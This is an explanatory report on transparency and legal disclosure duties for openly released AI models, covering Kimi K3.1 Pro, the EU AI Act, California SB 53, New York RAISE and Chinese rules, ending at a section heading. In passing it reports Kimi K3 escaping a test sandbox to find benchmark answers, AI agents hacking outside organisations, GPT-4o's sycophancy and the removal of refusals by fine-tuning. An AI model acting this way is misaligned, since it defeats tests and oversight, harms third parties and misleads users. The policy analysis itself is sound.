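# Transparency duties for openly released AI models

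## What an open release is and what can be disclosed about it

An openly released AI model is one that its developer has published for anyone to download. Transparency duties oblige the developer to disclose what the model can do, where it fails and what harm it could help to cause. Some of these duties come from law, others from company promises or the expectations of researchers and customers. Open release complicates these duties because the developer can no longer see how people use copies of the model, and can't correct or recall them. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much the developer should disclose, to whom, and how far disclosure can make up for the lost control.

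### Weights, hosting and download

A language model turns text into further text through a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that calculation until the output is useful. The final numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and a fairly short program to run them has the model. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at any one time.

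Kimi K3.1 Pro is a convenient example because people can use it in two ways. On 23 October 2026 Moonshot made it available through its website, apps and API (a connection through which other programs send requests to the model), and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. For those twelve days it was a hosted model, one that people can use only through the developer's own service. On 4 November Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became an open-weight model as well.

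Someone who uses Kimi through the website sends text to Moonshot's computers and gets text back, so Moonshot can require registration, label the model's output and act on breaches of its terms. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) requires users to register with a mobile phone number or with a third-party account tied to a real name. It prohibits, among other things, fraud, breaking into computer networks, reverse-engineering the model and tricking it past its safeguards. By default, Moonshot adds a visible notice and a hidden marker to what the model generates so that others can trace it. If Moonshot finds a breach, it may delete content, suspend the service or close the account without notice.

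Someone who downloads the model gets a set of files. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, whose files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Running Kimi K3 therefore takes a rack of specialised chips, owned or rented. Moonshot has no log of how the model is then used and no user account it could close. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, copy, change, sell and pass on the model free of charge. It also expressly permits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, which can change its behaviour cheaply. The main conditions are commercial. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The only condition on users' conduct is that they obey the law.

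The two routes also differ in their safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, and can run filters around the model that block such requests or the answers to them. The trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them and can try to remove them. The filters run on the developer's machines and are not included in the download.

Hosting by other companies falls between the website and the private copy. NVIDIA (2026) offers Kimi K3 on its own servers under its own trial terms, with a notice that it neither owns nor developed the model. Such a host can monitor its own customers and cut off their access, but it cannot control anyone else's copy.

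A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data or code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for a Harvard course on AI safety, Lambert (2026) uses "open source" only for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can repeat or study the training. He counts Kimi, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama as open-weight, and OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also requires the code but accepts, in place of the data, enough detail for others to re-create it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the data information that this definition requires. Mozilla also points to a fully open model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers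 and released with its data and code. But the leading downloadable models are only open-weight, even when their makers or the press call them open-source.

### What a developer can disclose

People learn what a model can do by testing it or from what its developer tells them, because nobody can work it out by reading trillions of numbers. The developer can disclose the model's intended uses, known limitations, training data, capability tests, tests of safeguards, and incidents.

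Information about intended uses matters most to downstream developers, who adapt a released model or build products on it. NVIDIA lists Kimi K3's intended uses as long software engineering jobs, office work, document analysis and a few others. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's own card, presents similar uses as selling points. Limitations are less prominent. Moonshot warns users of its website that answers may be wrong and that they should not base decisions about credit, jobs, housing or medical treatment directly on them. The Kimi K3 licence contains only a general disclaimer of warranty, so a person who downloads the model would have to look for such advice in the model card.

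Moonshot made an unusual disclosure about the training data and capabilities of K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, then published results from its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved 85.7%. The removal therefore had a modest effect, and the released model is still far better at this kind of hacking than Kimi K3.

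The value of such figures depends on who can repeat them. Outsiders could test K3.1 Pro on public benchmarks before its weights came out. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the hosted model on launch day, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, although Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote three days later that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights were released. Amazon (2026) later ran Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding agents, and got 63.3% for K3.1 Pro, where Moonshot had reported 65.7%. Even with the weights, outsiders still cannot check the hacking test result, because the test is Moonshot's own. To measure the effect of the cuts, they would also need the version trained without the cuts, which Moonshot did not release.

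Safeguard tests measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and how much effort it takes to get round the refusals. For a hosted model, the developer can test the whole service, including its filters. An open-weight model needs a harsher test because anyone who obtains it may tamper with it, changing the weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities. A worst-case evaluation measures what the model can do after a capable adversary has tampered with it. In Moonshot's case, it would show how much of the missing 9.5 points a buyer of hacking data could restore.

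Incidents are cases where a model caused or nearly caused harm, in testing or in use. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and found a benchmark's answers online, which drew scrutiny in August 2026. The developer of a hosted model can learn of misuse from its own logs. With an open-weight model, the people who run the copies have most of the evidence, so the developer can report only what it saw on its own machines and what others choose to tell it.

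Developers spread these six subjects over several kinds of document, with loose boundaries between them.

| Document | Usual content | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, test results, limitations and risks, often on the download page itself | Downstream developers |
| Technical report | Design, training method and capability results, sometimes training data | Researchers |
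| Safety report | Tests for dangerous abilities, tests of safeguards, incidents, and the case for releasing the model | Researchers and regulators |
| Acceptable use policy | Forbidden uses | Users, and downloaders where the licence includes it |
| Licence | Rights to copy, change and pass on the model, with conditions | Anyone who takes the files |

The licence and the acceptable use policy set rules, while the other three only give information. Meta's licence for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy, which is one reason the Open Source Initiative objects to calling them open-source. The policy gives Meta grounds to act against violators, but only if Meta finds out about the violation. Important information is not always where readers expect it. Moonshot put its hacking figures in a launch post, which Maier warned readers not to mistake for a technical report. Model cards range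 from detailed to nearly empty.

### Where the practice comes from

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a short document that should accompany every trained model and state its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, for instance by sex or skin type. Their examples were a smile detector and a classifier for abusive comments, both far narrower than a modern language model. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full version for fear of malicious use. It released increasingly large versions instead, with 774 million parameters (roughly, weights) in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November, by which time it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders had meanwhile built their own copy for about $50,000 in computing costs. OpenAI's approach became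 the template for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and checks the effects between steps. Moonshot's release looks similar because its model was available on a website twelve days before it could be downloaded, but the company had announced the deadline for the download on the first day.

### Open models in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, leads other open-weight models on most general measures. Its competitors include China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, France's Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, which was released on 1 December 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and handles only text. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a German guide to the release, the licence is Amazon's own and fairly generous, but not open source. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can download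 the weights or use the model on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock.

Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones. He took each model's score on an index that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368.

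The estimated lag depends on the index used. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its better-known Intelligence Index from version to version. Willison gave Kimi K3.1 Pro's score there as 55 in October, and KIberblick gave it as 47 in early December, a drop that more likely reflects harder tests than a worse model. Raschka's figure also applies only to a single date, because the lag grows daily until the next strong open release. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out, including the twelve days Moonshot waited between hosting the model and publishing it. Earlier open releases lagged by 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. None of these estimates counts the stronger models that laboratories have not released.

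The lag between open and closed models also varies a good deal by task, which a single number doesn't show. In the comparison Amazon published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9% on the coding test DeepSWE, the highest of all thirteen models, closed ones included. Mistral Large 4 scores 59.1%. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo leads the open-weight models with 20.5%, against 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. The lag in hacking ability also has to be measured separately. Still, the estimates for general ability agree well enough to support a rough rule that people will be able to run a model of similar ability without any monitoring about three to four months after a closed developer offers one under monitoring.

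### Four views of the duty

People who accept these facts still disagree about what the developer owes. Some hold that open release calls for fuller disclosure than hosting does, because the developer can no longer watch, warn or intervene after release. Defenders of open models reply that publishing weights is a form of transparency, since anyone can test them, and that heavy paperwork would fall on the developers who already share the most. Others would tie duties to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible, so developers would owe little for most open releases and a great deal for a few. Still others argue that disclosure is not enough for the most dangerous models, because a warning does not stop someone who already has the weights from misusing them.

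## What the law requires of open releases today

No law described here forbids developers from publishing the weights of a language model. Open releases fall under general laws on powerful AI models. These laws differ in how powerful a model must be to be covered and in whether openness changes the developer's duties. The European Union exempts some openly released models from part of the paperwork, but not the most capable ones. California and New York do not distinguish between open and hosted models. The US federal government has only a voluntary review, and China's binding rules mainly cover services offered to the public.

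### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. These are models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into products. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that many operations, so all the leading open-weight language models qualify.

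The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), placing on the market includes first uploading a model to a public repository for download in the EU or offering access through an API. The provider is the developer who uploads the files, not the site that stores them. If Moonshot offered the hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro to Europeans, its duties began at that launch, before the model could be downloaded. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

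A developer can stay outside the EU AI Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU takes on the provider's duties. Meta's terms for Llama 4 withhold the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products built on them. This would probably not keep Meta outside the Act, because the exclusion has to cover such products as well. Someone who modifies a released model becomes a provider only if the change is large, which normally means it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

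### What open-source models are spared

Article 53 of the Act sets four duties. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed in 2026, left them as they were. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
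- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers have to publish only the training summary. Its template has them list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the most heavily used domains. It does not cover dangerous abilities or failures.

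The Act waives the first two duties, and the requirement to appoint a representative, if a model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Lawmakers reasoned that a developer who publishes this information is already being transparent. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data because, according to the guidelines, published weights reveal little about that data.

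"Open-source" has a looser meaning here than in the Open Source Initiative's definition. A developer can keep the training code and data private and still qualify, so the exemption covers many models that are only open-weight. *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls this a minimal definition that guarantees neither access to the data nor the practical possibility of reproducing the model. It also warns of "open washing", in which companies advertise models as open even though the licences restrict their use.

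To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish information on how to use the model. According to the European Commission, this information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means needed to build it into other systems. A developer who publishes the weights with an almost empty model card therefore does not qualify. One who does qualify does not have to prepare a long private file for regulators. The guidelines give little detail on how fully the limitations must be described, and they do not require the description to cover what the model could do after tampering.

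### Which licences qualify

The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without payment. The guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence: a limit to research or non-commercial use, a ban on redistribution, a user threshold above which a company needs another licence, and a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses. The licence may require users to credit the developer, and it may include narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not unfairly single out groups of users.

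The Kimi K3 licence would probably fail this test because of its $20 million revenue limit. Under the guidelines, allowing free use up to a certain scale and requiring payment above it counts as charging for the model. Its rule about displaying the model's name looks more like attribution and would matter less. Meta's Llama licence has the same weakness as the revenue limit, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. The guidelines address part of inno3's complaint, at least for restrictions based on size.

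A developer can sell a hosted version and keep the exemption, as long as people can also get the model free and without conditions. Collecting personal data in exchange for access counts as payment, unless the developer uses the data only for security. A developer may check the identity of people who download the weights if it does not discriminate unfairly, for instance by country.

### The most capable models

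The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

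A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used at one time × tokens of training text,

where a token is a word or part of one. A model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's design, with 104 billion parameters in use at a time, would cross 10^25 after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a smaller model from 2025, on 15.5 trillion. Fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic training data count towards the total as well, so K3.1 Pro is very probably over the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is probably under it. Its base model used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1 has a permissive licence and would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it, although it was not far behind the best closed models when it came out.

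Providers estimate their own training compute, and under the guidelines the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. They don't have to count compute used for evaluations, or for a larger model whose outputs they used to train a smaller one. A developer could therefore distil a very powerful model into a small open-weight one and stay below 10^25 floating-point operations.

Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may come well before release. Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, calls this early notice especially important for models planned for open-source release, because compliance measures may be harder to apply afterwards. The provider can argue in the notice that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. An open-weight developer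 several months behind the leading closed models might well make this argument, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts it.

Article 55 sets out those extra duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the machines it runs on from theft and attack. All the duties under Articles 53 and 54 apply too, whatever the licence.

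Open release makes some of the Article 55 duties hard to perform and others pointless. A provider cannot protect weights from theft once it has given them to everyone. It can report only the incidents it hears about, and a company running its own copy has no duty under Article 55 to report them to the provider. The provider can still complete the evaluations and the risk assessment before release, so most of the useful work under Article 55 happens then.

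### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 give little detail on how to evaluate a model or what to document. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides more. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code gives a provider a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. A provider that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the same duties, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

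The Code's transparency chapter supplies a form for the documentation and gives providers 14 days to answer downstream developers' requests for necessary information. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Signatories write a framework that sets out in advance how much risk they will accept. They then send the AI Office a report on each model, with its test results and the case for releasing it. They must consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

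The public gets much less information than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they need not publish a model report for a model that is as safe as comparable ones already on the market. People who download an open-weight model may therefore never see the safety case its developer gave the regulator, even though they will run the model without supervision.

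The Code makes some allowance for openness by requiring signatories to protect a model's weights only until they publish them for download or delete them. It also calls for providers to look for incidents beyond their own logs, in news and police reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for downstream developers and users to report problems. These channels matter most for open-weight models.

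Among developers of open-weight models, Mistral and Amazon had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by January 2026, but Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not. The companies behind most of the strongest open releases therefore have to show the AI Office in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to impose penalties under this chapter since 2 August 2026. It can now also demand information, demand access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The law firm WSGR puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", the term used in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and to use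 its formal powers if these fail. Models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Withdrawal and recall are much weaker tools against an open-weight model, because an order would reach only the developer's own files and hosted service.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, had confirmed the requests without naming the recipients. Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. The Commission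 asked how developers guard against model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. An AI Office official had already complained in March that larger providers were slow to share information, including this summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Open-source models are not exempt from the summary, so this requirement is the part of the Act most likely to be enforced first against small open-weight developers.

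No case against an open-weight provider has become public. The publicly known investigations concern hosted models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since.

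The AI Office also has limited means to check what providers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement. According to an open letter that Uuk summarises, the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations, for instance about compute and test results. When a model's weights are open, the AI Office can check the test results by testing the model itself without asking for access, but it can't check compute from the weights, because the files don't record how much was used in training.

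### California and New York

California's main law on powerful models is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

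Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any conditions on its use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

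Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk and decide whether to deploy. They must follow the framework and review it every year. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must say what kind of information they removed and why. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation.

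SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which plainly includes publishing the weights. Openness matters for only a few provisions. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, so that requirement doesn't cover published weights. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is useful when someone running a private copy has the evidence.

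SB 53 gives the public more information than the EU's system does, but gives the regulator less. People who download a covered model can read a summary of its risk assessment, which they might never see under the EU Code. But SB 53 covers far fewer open releases. By the same estimate as before, a model of Kimi K3.1 Pro's design would need about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. This estimate is rough because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained on its successes, also adds to the total. Even so, the best open-weight models of 2026 may well fall between the EU's threshold and SB 53's.

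California's AB 2013, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the developer of any generative AI system offered to Californians to publish a summary of the system's training datasets. The law has no compute threshold, so it covers smaller models too, and it applies whether or not the developer charges for the system. It sets no penalty of its own.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE) in December 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million and similar requirements to publish frameworks and reports. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. RAISE has no exemption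 for open models either. Illinois has a similar law that can be triggered by developing a model as well as by deploying it, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

### One release under two laws

Suppose an American company with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 operations and has never trained a larger model. It plans to publish the weights on Hugging Face, free of charge and under a permissive licence. This amount of compute is realistic, since Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

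In the EU, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations. It may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the company must test the model adversarially, assess and reduce its systemic risks, prepare both sets of documentation, write a copyright policy, publish the training summary and appoint a representative in the EU. The permissive licence does not exempt it from any of these duties. If it has signed the Code, it also sends the AI Office its safety framework and model report. After the upload, it must keep the documents up to date and report serious incidents it learns of. The maximum fine is 3% of its turnover, or $300 million.

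Under California law, the same model is not a frontier model because it was trained with half the necessary compute. SB 53 therefore does not require the company to produce a transparency report, safety framework or incident reports, although AB 2013 requires it to publish a summary of the training data. If the company's further training takes the total past 10^26 operations, the new version becomes a frontier model, and the company must publish a transparency report, including a summary of its risk assessment, by the day of release. New York would treat both versions similarly.

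The table also includes a smaller model from the same company, with the same licence and a tenth of the compute, to show how much difference the EU exemption makes.

| Duty | EU, 5 × 10^25 | EU, 5 × 10^24 | California, 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the regulator | Within two weeks | None | None |
| Technical file for the regulator | Yes | No | No |
| Capabilities and limitations | To downstream developers | To the public, as a condition of the exemption | No |
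| Training-data summary | Public | Public | Public |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment and adversarial testing | Yes | No | No |
| Serious incident reports | Yes | No | No |

The same release can require a full safety assessment under EU law but almost nothing under California law. In practice the EU law may set the standard, since a company that has prepared an assessment for the EU's AI Office can publish it everywhere with little extra work. But neither law requires the company to show that assessment to Americans who download the model.

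### The federal review in Washington

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt from the resulting review. As of August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot see how it defines open-weight models or why it exempts them. If the report is right, the review leaves out the releases where a prior check would matter most, because a developer can restrict a hosted model if the government finds a problem later but cannot recall published weights. There is no known penalty for developers that decline to take part in the review.

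### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to regulators who ask, and they face warnings or suspension if they break the rules. Rules in force since September 2025 require services to label AI-generated content, which is why Moonshot marks Kimi's output. The measures do not specifically address publishing weights. A downloaded copy need not label its output, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can remove any labelling built into the weights.

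Official guidance comes closer to a duty of disclosure. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, it advises open-source developers and communities to work together on rules for disclosing risks, define prohibited uses clearly and spell out security obligations. The advice sets no format, deadline or penalty. It still matters because Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models and official guidance in China often precedes binding standards.

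The Commerce Ministry's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 would affect open releases more directly. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Weights that anyone can already download would therefore be exempt, but the first release of a listed technology might still need a licence. In that case, the developer would have to tell the ministry about the model before publishing it, but would not have to give any new information to the people who download it.

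## The view that open release calls for fuller disclosure

The EU requires less of many developers who publish their weights, while California and New York apply the same requirements to them as to developers who host their models. Some safety researchers think open release should raise the standard instead. A developer who publishes the weights largely gives up the ability to monitor and repair the model, so what it learns and discloses before release has to partly make up for that.

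*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of the factual premises behind this view. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to stating the duty. It recommends that developers who plan to publish a highly capable model assess its risks more thoroughly than they otherwise would, because they cannot reverse the release. Neither group opposes open models in general. Casper and colleagues want a balance of open-weight and proprietary development, and Seger and colleagues wrote that open release had so far done much more good than harm.

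### What the developer gives up

Nobody can recall a published model, because existing copies keep working and their holders can pass them on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends taking down the files of a model that turns out to be harmful, because this slows its spread. The developer can also offer a safer replacement, which gives people less reason to keep the old version. Even when a developer restricts access, the weights can leak. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week they were public.

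Fixes spread slowly for a similar reason. Seger and colleagues point to ordinary open-source software, where users usually fail to install security patches, even when the licence requires it. Many don't know a patch exists, or find that the new version doesn't work with the rest of their system. Users of AI models may also have less reason to update, because an ordinary patch usually protects the person who installs it, whereas a safety update to a model often removes something the old version would do. Someone who uses an image generator to make nude art, for example, has a reason to keep the version that allows it.

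Some developers publish safety filters alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. The UK AI Security Institute still thinks such filters are worth releasing because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give downstream developers something to build on.

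A company that moves from a hosted model to a downloaded one may lose protections it never knew it had, so it needs information about them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight language models, warns businesses that they may have to add safeguards to match those built into OpenAI's own services. OpenAI called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the models into many different systems and decide how to keep those systems safe.

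The developer also can no longer see how people use the model. Tse and colleagues note that the developer can't detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It can look for indirect signs, such as abuse of a similar hosted model or modified versions that people post publicly, but someone using a private copy leaves neither. Casper and colleagues add that an open-weight model is often modified several times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

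Hosting gives the developer only partial control. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the service, which Tse and colleagues point out can override its safeguards. A host also sees little of what customers do with the output. But it can inspect the data a customer submits for fine-tuning and close the customer's account. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot screen users.

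A further premise is that people who use a model consent to its terms, but victims of fraud or cyberattacks carried out with it have not consented to anything. Seger and colleagues argue that open release gives more developers a say in how AI develops but gives the wider public little influence over decisions about AI, including whether to release a model openly. They suggest citizens' assemblies and other forms of public deliberation for the most important choices.

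Consent is the weakest reason for treating open release differently, because a person harmed through a hosted model never agreed to the risk either. The difference is that a person harmed through a private copy can't complain to a company that is able to cut off the offender, as someone harmed through a hosted model can. If disclosure came early enough for the developer to change its plans, it would at least let the public and its representatives object, though this would not amount to consent.

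### GPT-4o and gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a service gives a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the old model back roughly two days after OpenAI recognised the problem and five days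 after the rollout began.

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or to make them directly harmful, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. In September the download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, showed 3,626,226 downloads of the larger model over the previous month. This probably overstates the number of users, because one organisation may download the same files many times, but it also excludes copies shared privately.

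If gpt-oss had turned out to have the same flaw as the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have published corrected weights and recommended a better system prompt, but it could not have made anyone use them.

The GPT-4o case also poses a difficulty for those who want fuller disclosure, because OpenAI tested the update and still missed its sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. A full report of the test scores would therefore have reassured readers, though one that also included the testers' doubts and listed what nobody had tested might have given them some warning.

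Tests will always have gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot problems its tests miss, and it promised to explain known limitations even when it makes small updates. The developer of an open-weight model sees much less of that use and may learn of a flaw later, if at all. So besides publishing a document on release day, the developer needs a way to receive reports from users and send out corrections.

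### Four kinds of user

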